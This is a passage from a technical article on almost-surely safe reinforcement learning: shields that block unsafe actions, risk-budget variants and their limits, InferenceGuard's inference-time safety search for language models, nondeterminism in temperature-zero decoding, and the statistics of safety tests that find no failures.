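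The certificate requires unlimited control if the noise keeps its strength near the boundary, because σ²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero and μ must grow with it. In the example, the controller has to push with strength 100 at h = 0.01 and 10,000 at h = 0.0001, but every real motor has a maximum. Unlimited control is not needed if the noise fades quickly enough near the boundary. If σ = h, for example, μ = h is enough.

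Even unlimited control is not enough if it grows too slowly near the boundary. With constant noise and μ = 1/√h, So and colleagues show that the system reaches the boundary with positive probability. For σ = 1 and a start at h = 1, their formula gives a probability of 5/e⁴, or about 9 percent. With the same σ and μ = c/h, the system almost surely never reaches the boundary if c is at least 1/2.

A digital controller cannot meet the condition exactly, even with an unlimited motor, because its command stays fixed between updates. If it updates every millisecond, Brownian noise still has a positive probability of carrying the system across the boundary before the next update.

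## A shield that removes unsafe actions and leaves the rest random

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent is running, so it works with any policy, whereas a certificate shows that one particular policy is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to use a shield. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe.

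The list has to take the future into account. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but by then braking is useless, so the shield has to intervene while the car can still stop. The classical shield does this in three steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a program runs the deletion test for almost-sure safety, which leaves the set of states from which the agent can avoid all bad states for certain.
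2. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the set.
3. When the policy proposes a distribution over actions, the shield sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues checks single actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) added the third step for policies that randomise, which is to choose uniformly among the allowed actions if the policy puts all its probability on blocked ones.

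Suppose that a softmax policy has to choose between two goals and a cliff, and that each action settles the outcome for good:

| Action | Probability from the network | Probability after shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0.3 | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 |
| Go over the cliff | 0.2 | 0 |

With the shield, the policy can still reach either goal but can no longer reach the cliff. No deterministic policy can keep both goals possible, because it would have to choose one. The greedy version of this network is also safe, but it never goes to goal 2.

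A program gets the same probabilities by leaving the cliff's score out of the softmax formula or by resampling until it draws an allowed action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the first method, known as masking, for small grid games. Its software writes a model of the game for the model checker PRISM, computes a shield from the model and trains a network with a version of PPO that masks blocked actions.

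### Why the shielded policy is safe

As the deletion test showed, a policy that starts in the surviving set is almost surely safe exactly when its support contains only allowed actions after every possible history. The shield removes all other actions from the support, so it makes any policy safe. This holds whether the policy samples from a softmax layer, draws hidden modes or depends on its whole history, because no blocked action reaches the environment.

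The shield never changes a policy that was already almost surely safe. Such a policy assigns positive probability only to allowed actions, so their probabilities already add up to one, and dividing by that sum leaves them unchanged.

The example with two goals extends to any finite MDP and any finite number of goals of the form "reach one of these states". Suppose that for each goal, some almost surely safe policy reaches it with positive probability. Then a single shielded softmax policy is almost surely safe and reaches each goal with positive probability.

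To prove this, take any of the goals and a safe policy that may reach it. Some finite history h ending in the goal has positive probability under that policy. The shield allows every action in h because it never blocks a safe policy. The softmax policy gives each of these actions a positive probability, which the shield does not lower because it divides it by a number no larger than one. Every factor of P(h) is therefore positive, so the shielded policy may follow h to the goal.

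For policies without full support, the same product shows that shielding never makes a history of only allowed actions less likely. Shielding can therefore make a goal unreachable only if every path the policy could take to it includes a blocked action.

Shielding can also preserve goals that must recur. Suppose the patrol robot had another action at the hub that sent it down a staircase. A shielded softmax policy with bounded scores would never take that action, and it would still almost surely visit A and B infinitely often, because shielding can only raise the probability of going to each.

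### How the replacement rule changes the odds

A requirement for an exact probability is less robust, because it depends on what the shield does with the probability of the blocked action. In the example, the policy proposes the cliff 20 percent of the time:

| When the policy draws the cliff, the shield | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| draws again from the policy (same as rescaling) | 0.625 | 0.375 |
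| picks one of the goals by a fair coin toss | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| always picks goal 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| always picks goal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rules are safe and keep both goals possible. But the rule that always picks goal 1 fails if goal 2 must have a probability of at least 0.35, and only the rule that always picks goal 2 makes the goals equally likely.

Rescaling preserves the odds between allowed actions in a single state, but it can change the odds between whole safe runs. Suppose an agent first turns left or right with probability 1/2 each. Going right is always safe, but after going left the unshielded policy takes a fatal action 90 percent of the time. Only 1 in 11 of that policy's safe runs go left (0.05/(0.05 + 0.5)). The shielded agent still goes left half the time, because turning left is not itself unsafe.

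Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use a softer rule that multiplies the probability of each action by an estimate of how likely the action is to be safe, and then rescales. If every estimate is 0 or 1, the rule matches a classical shield. But if the estimate for the cliff is 0.01 instead of 0, the agent goes over it with probability 0.002/0.802, or about 0.25 percent, so the policy is not almost surely safe. Ascari and colleagues apply the rule to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and learn the estimates from experience. On one map, this reduced violations during training by 87 percent compared with an unshielded agent that had the same manoeuvres to choose from.

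### Delta-shields

A classical shield blocks every action that could make a failure unavoidable, however small the chance. On a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, Heck and colleagues found that such a shield left only 2 percent of a reward-seeking agent's choices unchanged. In other systems no policy is completely safe, so designers may prefer to limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

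An early attempt was the delta-shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Let m(s) be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state s, and m(s, a) the lowest risk that is achievable after taking action a there. The shield allows the action if

δ · m(s, a) ≤ m(s),

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 1/2, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

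This rule does not limit the total risk. The value m(s, a) is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible after taking a, but the shield does not make it do so. An example from Heck and colleagues can be recast as a courier's route over three railway crossings. At each of the first two, the courier can use a safe bridge or run across the tracks, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The third has no bridge, so the lowest achievable risk from any crossing onwards is 0.1. Running across at either of the first two raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. That is less than double, so a delta-shield with δ = 1/2 allows it both times. A courier who always runs has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds a limit of 0.2. With twenty optional crossings instead of two, the risk would be about 0.89.

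Even one permitted action can push the risk above the limit. If the limit and the lowest achievable risk are both 0.1, the same shield allows an action after which a risk of 0.14 is unavoidable. The rule can also be too strict. If a completely safe policy exists, m(s) is zero at the start, and for any δ above zero the shield allows only actions that add no risk. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

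### Why no shield can do both

When the limit is zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can do both.

In their example, the environment sends the agent to one of two rooms with probability 1/2 each. In either room, the agent can take a harmless action or a fatal one. The limit on the risk is 1/2.

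| Policy | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal action in room 1 only | 1/2 | Yes |
| Fatal action in room 2 only | 1/2 | Yes |
| Fatal action in both rooms | 1 | No |

A shield that leaves every safe policy unchanged has to allow the fatal action in both rooms, because one safe policy takes it in room 1 and another takes it in room 2. The shield therefore also allows an agent that takes the fatal action in both rooms, and that agent always fails. The shield cannot detect this, because each run visits only one room, where the agent behaves exactly like one of the safe policies.

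Other limits need only an extra random step at the start. For a limit of 0.1, the environment first causes a failure with probability 0.05, ends the run harmlessly with probability 0.85, or sends the agent to the two rooms with probability 0.1. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk inside the rooms is at most 1/2.

The problem disappears when the limit is zero because, as with a mixture of policies, the total risk is zero only if every part of it is zero. The shield can therefore check each room separately. With a positive limit, the risks in both rooms count towards the same total, so the risk allowed in one depends on what the agent would do in the other.

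The theorem covers shields that can use the full history of the run and the full distribution the policy proposes at each step. It assumes only that they cannot query the policy at other states. A verifier with access to the network can do this by building the whole induced Markov chain, as Gross and Spieker did, but it must rebuild the chain whenever training changes the network.

### Assuming the best or the worst

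No shield can do both, so Heck and colleagues define two shields that each give up part of one guarantee. Both update a total as the run proceeds. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the actions with the lowest achievable risk.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible wherever the shield cannot observe it. After each choice, it adds

P(history so far) · (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it).

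It allows a choice as long as the total is at most the limit minus m(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. For the courier with a limit of 0.2, this allowance is 0.1. Running across at the first crossing uses 0.09, so the shield allows it. Running across at the second would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the allowance, so the shield blocks it. But in the two-room example, each fatal action uses exactly the allowance of 1/2, so the shield allows both and the agent can fail with certainty. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices on the current run are compatible with some safe policy.

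The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much each choice lowers the highest possible risk, again weighted by the probability of the history. It allows a risky choice only once the total reaches the highest possible risk at the start minus the limit, which is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 for the courier. Taking the first bridge lowers the highest possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081, so the courier may run across at the second crossing. In the two rooms, the shield blocks both fatal actions. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but it may block safe policies.

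For example, the optimistic shield lets a courier toss a fair coin at the first crossing, because the toss uses only 0.045 of the optimistic allowance. The pessimistic shield blocks the same toss, which provides only 0.0405 of the 0.071 it requires. If the limit is zero, both shields allow exactly what the classical shield allows.

### Shields that use up the whole budget

A shield is saturated if it always keeps the risk within the limit and could not allow any further policy without exceeding that limit. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in room 1 and another only in room 2. A third kind splits the permitted risk between the rooms, allowing the fatal action with probability at most p in room 1 and at most 1 − p in room 2. None of these shields is better than the others in general, so choosing one requires deciding which policies matter most.

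Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but for MDPs with loops the proof gives no way to compute one. They approximate it by starting with the classical shield and going through a log of the agent's past choices. They add a choice to the shield if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order of the log affects the result, because choices added early leave less room under the limit for later ones.

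A program can also build the shield while the agent operates, but it must update the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, an agent that reached room 1 or room 2 would immediately get permission for the fatal action in that room. Every version of the shield would satisfy the limit, yet the agent would always fail.

The table shows results for an agent trained for reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 0.2. The agent delivers parcels by drone in two grid worlds with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. Each percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over the first 50 steps.

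| Shield | Small world: risk | Small world: unchanged | Large world: risk | Large world: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Additive delta-shield | 0.24 | 100% | 0.14 | 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.24 | 100% | 0.59 | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Built from a log of a million steps | 0.20 | 66% | 0.20 | 74% |
| Built during operation | 0.16 | 54% | 0.20 | 73% |

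The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one, and the optimistic shield broke the limit in both worlds. The additive delta-shield had no effect in the small world but did better than the constructed shields in the large one, where it stayed within the limit and changed fewer choices. An engineer could use it, but would first have to check the resulting risk for each new agent.

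The constructed shields stayed within the limit by design. Their advantage over the classical shield depends on the limit and the agent. With a limit of 0.05, the shield built from a log left only 26 percent of choices unchanged in the small world. For an agent that moved at random in that world, this shield was no more permissive than the classical one, probably because long random histories rarely repeat.

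The measured risks of the optimistic shield can be too low. In a power-management test, the shield changed almost none of the agent's choices, yet the measured risk was about 0.16 with the shield and 0.48 without it. The lower figure came from simulated episodes of 50 steps, so it probably excludes later failures.

### Declaring the risk in advance

A shield can avoid the impossibility result if the agent reveals more of its plan. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the remaining risk budget to the state, and with each action the agent must also divide this budget among the possible next states. In the two rooms, an agent that plans the fatal action only in room 1 assigns 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which averages 1/2. An agent that plans it in both rooms would need a budget of 1 in each, and the shield rejects this division before the agent enters either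 room.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in an extension of this method, every policy that follows the rules is safe. An agent that follows the rules can also earn almost as much reward as any safe policy. If the limit is zero, the agent has no budget to divide, so the shield works like the classical one.

The drawback is a larger set of actions, which makes learning harder. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler rule with a backup policy trained for safety. At step t, the shield allows the agent's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit εₜ for that step. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. In a media-streaming test, the method received an average reward of −21.4, compared with −26.0 for the method that divides a budget. In a grid game, it received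 26.3, compared with 19.0.

But their safety theorem is slightly too strong. It bounds the total risk by ε when the step limits sum to at most ε and the backup policy's initial risk is below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each of two steps has a limit of 0.05. The first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.09, so the backup policy acts. At the second step, the agent proposes an action with a risk of 0.04 although a safe one is available, and the shield allows it. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 · 0.04 ≈ 0.126, which exceeds ε. A correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits, because each permitted action adds less than its limit. The original bound therefore holds whenever the backup policy starts with no risk.

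### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof for the classical shield is about the model, so it carries over to the real system only if the model includes every transition that can really happen. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a coarse model on this condition. The model's probabilities can be wrong, because almost-sure safety depends only on which transitions are possible. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter, but a missing one can make it allow an unsafe action. For example, if the ground beside a cliff occasionally gives way and the model omits this, the shield lets the agent walk there.

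The shield also needs full information about the current state. If its sensors cannot distinguish a position with a cliff on the left from one with a cliff on the right, it can allow only actions that are safe in both, which rules out turning either way. If the agent also cannot stop or go straight ahead, the shield has no action left to allow.

Finally, a safe action must always be available. The deletion test guarantees this for an agent that starts in the surviving set, but not for one that starts outside it or is pushed out by an unmodelled event. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a positive risk threshold. In states where no action meets it, the shield allows the action closest to the threshold and any others within a chosen margin of it. The agent can then continue, but without the original guarantee.

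### Shields from uncertain or learned models

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them from data, but the resulting guarantees vary considerably. *ProSh* (2025) learns a cost function without a model and bounds the expected discounted cost, which does not rule out failures on individual runs.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the possible transitions are known and estimate their probabilities while the agent learns. They recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. Like a delta-shield, it does not account for risk the agent has already taken. On 5 percent of training steps, the agent explores at random without regard to the shield, because a strict early shield could otherwise keep it from collecting the data needed to relax the restrictions.

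In a task where the agent must avoid falling into a gravity well, this reduced the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy from 99 percent without a shield to about 4 percent. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, 40 percent of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield, but no episodes were unsafe when it looked 100 steps ahead or more.

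Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version that estimates the model. It stays within the step limits with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, provided that the danger of an action can be detected within a fixed number of steps. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of visits needed. The permitted error must be smaller than the step limit, so no finite number of visits is enough for a limit of zero.

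Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an interval for each transition probability and build a robust shield, which enforces the limit for every model within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit in the real system. The experiments used intervals with 95 percent confidence. When data were scarce, shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often failed to enforce the limit, while the robust shields enforced it. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a robust shield. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, so the theorem supports the method more strongly than the tests do.

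For almost-sure safety, the main difficulty is again that no finite sample can show that a probability is zero. Even if an agent takes an action 20,000 times without falling, the 95 percent interval for the probability of a fall extends to about 1 in 5,400. A shield with a limit of zero would therefore have to block every action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe two ways around this. If the possible transitions are known in advance, the intervals for all other transitions are exactly zero. The classical shield for a limit of zero then needs no samples. Alternatively, an engineer may know a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.01 and 368 samples of an action all led to the same state, the engineer can rule out any other transition with 95 percent confidence.

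That confidence applies to the model, not to individual runs. If the learned list of possible transitions is complete, the shielded agent fails with probability zero. If the list omits a fatal transition, the shield may allow the same dangerous action on every run.

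## A language model meant to be almost surely safe

A classical shield needs a list of the actions that can make harm unavoidable. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network scores every token in its vocabulary, a softmax layer turns the scores into positive probabilities, and a sampler draws the next token. The model can therefore write any text, so it is almost surely safe only if every possible text is safe.

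In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set out to build an almost surely safe language model. Without retraining the network, their system, InferenceGuard, searches the continuations the network proposes for a response that stays within a fixed budget of harm.

### A budget that runs down

Ji and colleagues model text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and each action adds a token. The environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A task cost measures how unhelpful the finished response is, and a safety cost can penalise harmful content at any token. A constrained MDP would limit the expected safety cost, but Ji and colleagues want the limit to hold for every response.

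They adapt a construction that Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed for control tasks such as balancing a pendulum. It adds the remaining safety budget z to the state. The budget starts at d, and each step changes it to

z′ = (z − c) ÷ γ,

where c is the safety cost of the step and γ is the discount factor. Dividing by γ accounts for later costs counting less. With d = 10 and γ = 1, three sentences with costs of 3, 5 and 4 reduce the budget to 7, then 2, then −2. Safety costs are never negative, so a budget that has fallen below zero stays there. The limit on the total cost has become a safety specification: never enter a state in which z is negative.

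The construction then makes the task cost infinite whenever the budget has run out. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single objective. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle such problems but cannot work with infinite costs, so both papers replace infinity with a large number n.

The extra variable z matters more for a pendulum than for a text. An agent can't tell from a pendulum's angle and speed how much of its budget it has used. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the state in a double-pendulum task, the agent became too cautious, leaving part of its budget unused and performing the task worse. A text contains its own history, so a program could always recompute z from it, and including z only saves the network that work.

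### The almost-sure theorem

The main theorem of Ji and colleagues concerns the version with infinite cost. If an optimal policy exists and its expected cost is finite, then it keeps the total safety cost within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so has a lower expected task cost.

If responses over the budget had any positive probability, their infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite. A finite expected cost therefore means that their probability is zero.

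The paper explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one". Taken literally, this describes limit-sure satisfaction, where the probability can come as close to one as desired without reaching it. The proof establishes the stronger property of almost-sure satisfaction, where the probability equals one.

Much of the result follows from the finite-cost assumption, which already implies that every prompt has a response within the budget. A second theorem shows that a policy can use the network's internal values instead of the text. It assumes that these values determine the costs and the next internal values, that the costs are bounded, non-negative and lower semi-continuous (they cannot jump upwards at an isolated point), and that transitions depend continuously on the internal values. Then an optimal policy exists for every finite n, and the optimal costs converge to those of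 the infinite version as n grows.

For text, a finite n can be enough because the environment is deterministic. If every prompt has a response within the budget that costs less than n, an optimal policy never chooses one over the budget. In a random environment, an action might reduce the task cost by 1 but break the budget with probability 1/1000. An agent that minimises the expected cost takes this action if n is below 1,000, and a rarer violation would require a larger n. Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations in their experiments, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more of them, which they attribute to numerical problems.

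A nearly optimal policy has no such guarantee. If n is 100 more than the cost of the best safe response, a policy whose expected cost is within 0.1 of the optimum may exceed the budget with probability up to 0.1/100, or 0.1 percent.

### From the theorem to the program

InferenceGuard searches through sampled responses and does not compute the optimal policy. In the main experiments, it samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and extends those, until the responses are 128 tokens long. A second network, the critic, helps rank unfinished responses by predicting whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the response will be. If no continuation looks safe, the program makes the tokens it has already tried less likely and samples once more. It then proceeds with the continuations it has, even if none looks safe.

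Ji and colleagues tested the system on Alpaca-7B, which was not trained for safety, and Beaver-7B-v3, which was. They used 3,400 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions for testing safety. They counted a response as safe if its total safety cost was at most 10.

| Method | Safe responses | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
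| Alpaca-7B, beam search with the safety budget | 61.79% | 8.69 | 82 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 alone | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, beam search with the safety budget | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard without critic | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

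The improvement is large for both models, but the theorem does not explain it. With Alpaca-7B, about 305 responses exceeded the budget, whereas an almost surely safe policy would have zero probability of exceeding it.

One reason is that the critic only approximates the function in the theorem. Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses from the base model to each training prompt, so it predicts how the base model would finish a text rather than how the best policy would.

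The search is also finite, so it can miss every safe response. If 99 percent of the base model's responses to some prompt are harmful, 128 independent samples will all be harmful with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. The real search works in blocks and is more efficient than independent sampling, but it still returns a response when every candidate is over the budget.

A designer could remove this failure by adding a shield that checks each finished response and replaces it with a fixed refusal if it is over the budget. As long as the refusal always scores within the budget, every response returned would too, however badly the critic and the search performed.

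Even then, the guarantee would cover only a score, the safety cost, which comes from a cost model, a neural network trained to recognise harm. The same network supplied the critic's training data, guided the search and judged the results, so the 100 percent means that it flagged none of the responses. It might also flag very little in a useless text. On Beaver-7B-v3, another method, which used the cost model to choose each token, was rated safe 98.4 percent of the time, but its average reward was 0.01 and the printed examples of its responses are barely coherent.

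Searching can make it more likely that a judge's error lets a harmful response through. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 1 percent of harmful responses. If all 128 candidates are harmful and the errors are independent, the judge passes at least one of them with probability 72 percent, and the search then selects a harmful response.

The theory also requires that safety costs are never negative. Otherwise, a response could exceed its budget and later negative costs could bring its total back under the limit. Many of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative, so the raw scores break this assumption unless the program sets negative scores to zero before adding them up.

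*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that makes small changes to the numbers representing the prompt inside the network, in order to lower the harm score that OpenAI's moderation service gives the response. Across five models, the method removed nearly all the responses that the service had flagged. The same difficulty arises here, because the service was both the target and the judge, but this paper does not claim almost-sure safety.

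### Which policy is running

A proof about a language model has to specify how the program chooses tokens. The same network can produce very different policies, depending on a few settings:

- The temperature is a number by which the program divides all scores before applying softmax. A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature zero, the program simply takes the most likely token, which gives the greedy policy.
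- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens with a total probability of at least p, and rescales those.

Suppose that only four tokens are available:

| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
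| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

Changing the temperature from one positive value to another leaves the support the same, so it cannot make an unsafe model almost surely safe. Top-k and top-p sampling shrink the support, and whether the model can produce a harmful text then depends on its weights. But they remove unlikely tokens rather than the dangerous ones a shield would remove. If token 4 is the only harmless one, truncation that removes it guarantees harm. Ji and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so any text could appear among the candidates.

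### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by asking Qwen3-235B about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

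The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down to 1000 each time, but it calculates 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. The order of addition therefore affects the result. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the software chooses an order that suits the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet, and if two tokens are almost tied, the most likely one may change.

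Thinking Machines Lab found that the usual calculation gives identical results whenever the batch is the same. Many people had blamed the numerical differences on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but this plays no part in the usual calculation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the random number generator's seed controls the sampler's draws but does not remove these differences.

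The MDP leaves out the load on the server, which is part of the environment. The greedy policy is deterministic for each batch size, but it looks random to a user. A certificate for the greedy policy that assumes exact arithmetic, or a single batch size, may not cover the policy that runs on the server.

With truncation, a tiny difference in scores can change the support of the distribution. Suppose a program uses top-p sampling with p = 0.9, and the third most likely token, which is harmful, has a probability of 0.05. If the first two tokens have a total probability of 0.9001, the program removes the third. If rounding lowers that total to 0.8999, the program keeps the third token and draws it about 5 percent of the time.

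In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how batching affects token probabilities. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside different prompts, on four models and four kinds of processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This follows from softmax, where a change of 0.1 in a token's score moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.001 by only about 0.0001. Batching therefore affects sampled responses as well as greedy ones. Unlike a change of temperature, it can also change which tokens rank as more probable.

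*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can also change a model's responses under greedy decoding. The problem is worst for models that reason at length, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

### Removing the variation

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. After this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 responses rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this method for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

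Another remedy is to calculate with more digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's most likely token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32:

| Number format | Changes in the most likely token, out of 32,640 |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, fewest digits) | 320 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 45 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0 |

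They also found that the result depends on the length of the text, in ways that could mislead a tester. At 512 tokens, batching did not affect the relevant scores for any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32 but changed more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained models to widen the gap between the two highest scores. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of responses that differed between the two conditions fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The training made near-ties rarer but did not make the rounding errors smaller, so those errors could still reverse the order of the two scores in any near-tie that remained.

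### When a refusal changes

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on the batch in which the request is processed. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to models at temperature zero in batches of different sizes. In a first study of three small models, the safety label assigned by an automated judge changed in 0.51 percent of cases. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were real, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16 percent. Across 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and more of the changes were towards refusal than away from it.

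Kadadekar then reran 55 of the suspicious cases. Of these, 22 changed again with standard software, but none changed with calculations that do not depend on the batch. The effect is small, but a safety test that sends one prompt at a time evaluates a slightly different policy from the one users interact with.

Ordinary sampling makes a bigger difference. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures and with five random seeds. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, the label changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts. Some of those changes came from noise in the judging, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero for one model.

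Larsen also compared two language models as judges and found that they agreed on 89.1 percent of the labels. Another judge might therefore disagree with some of the labels behind InferenceGuard's 100 percent result.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that number is below 5 percent, a clean test would be surprising, so a tester can reject such values of p with 95 percent confidence. The largest value that survives is

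1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,400 | 0.088% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The bound is never zero. The third row corresponds to InferenceGuard's result on Beaver-7B-v3. If the prompts are a random sample of those the model will meet, the data are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in about 1,135 responses. A service that answers a million such prompts a day could have about 880 failures daily. The bound does not hold for users who choose prompts to cause harm, because their prompts are not a random sample.

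It also averages over prompts. A test with one response per prompt gives little information about any particular prompt, and a model that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 would get through 3,400 trials without a failure about 71 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to other tests that found no failures. Sootla and colleagues describe some of their policies as safe with probability one because no test run exceeded the budget. But they ran each trained policy 100 times, which cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 percent. If the steps are treated as independent, the 32,640 steps without a change in float32 cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 11,000 per step, or almost 9 percent over a 1,000-token response. The true rate may be far lower because float32 rounding errors are tiny, but the count alone does not show that.

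A failed test is more informative than a passed one. When a program draws from a finite set of tokens, every text it produces had positive probability, so one harmful response refutes almost-sure safety. An ordinary softmax model gives every harmful text positive probability, so a tester can rule out almost-sure safety without observing a harmful response.

### Specifications that samples cannot teach

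Learning a safe policy from samples runs into a related obstacle. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) for specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express requirements such as "never reach a bad state" and "eventually reach the dock". Learning is PAC if a number of samples fixed in advance is enough to find, with high probability, a policy nearly as good as the best one. The number may depend on the size of the MDP and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

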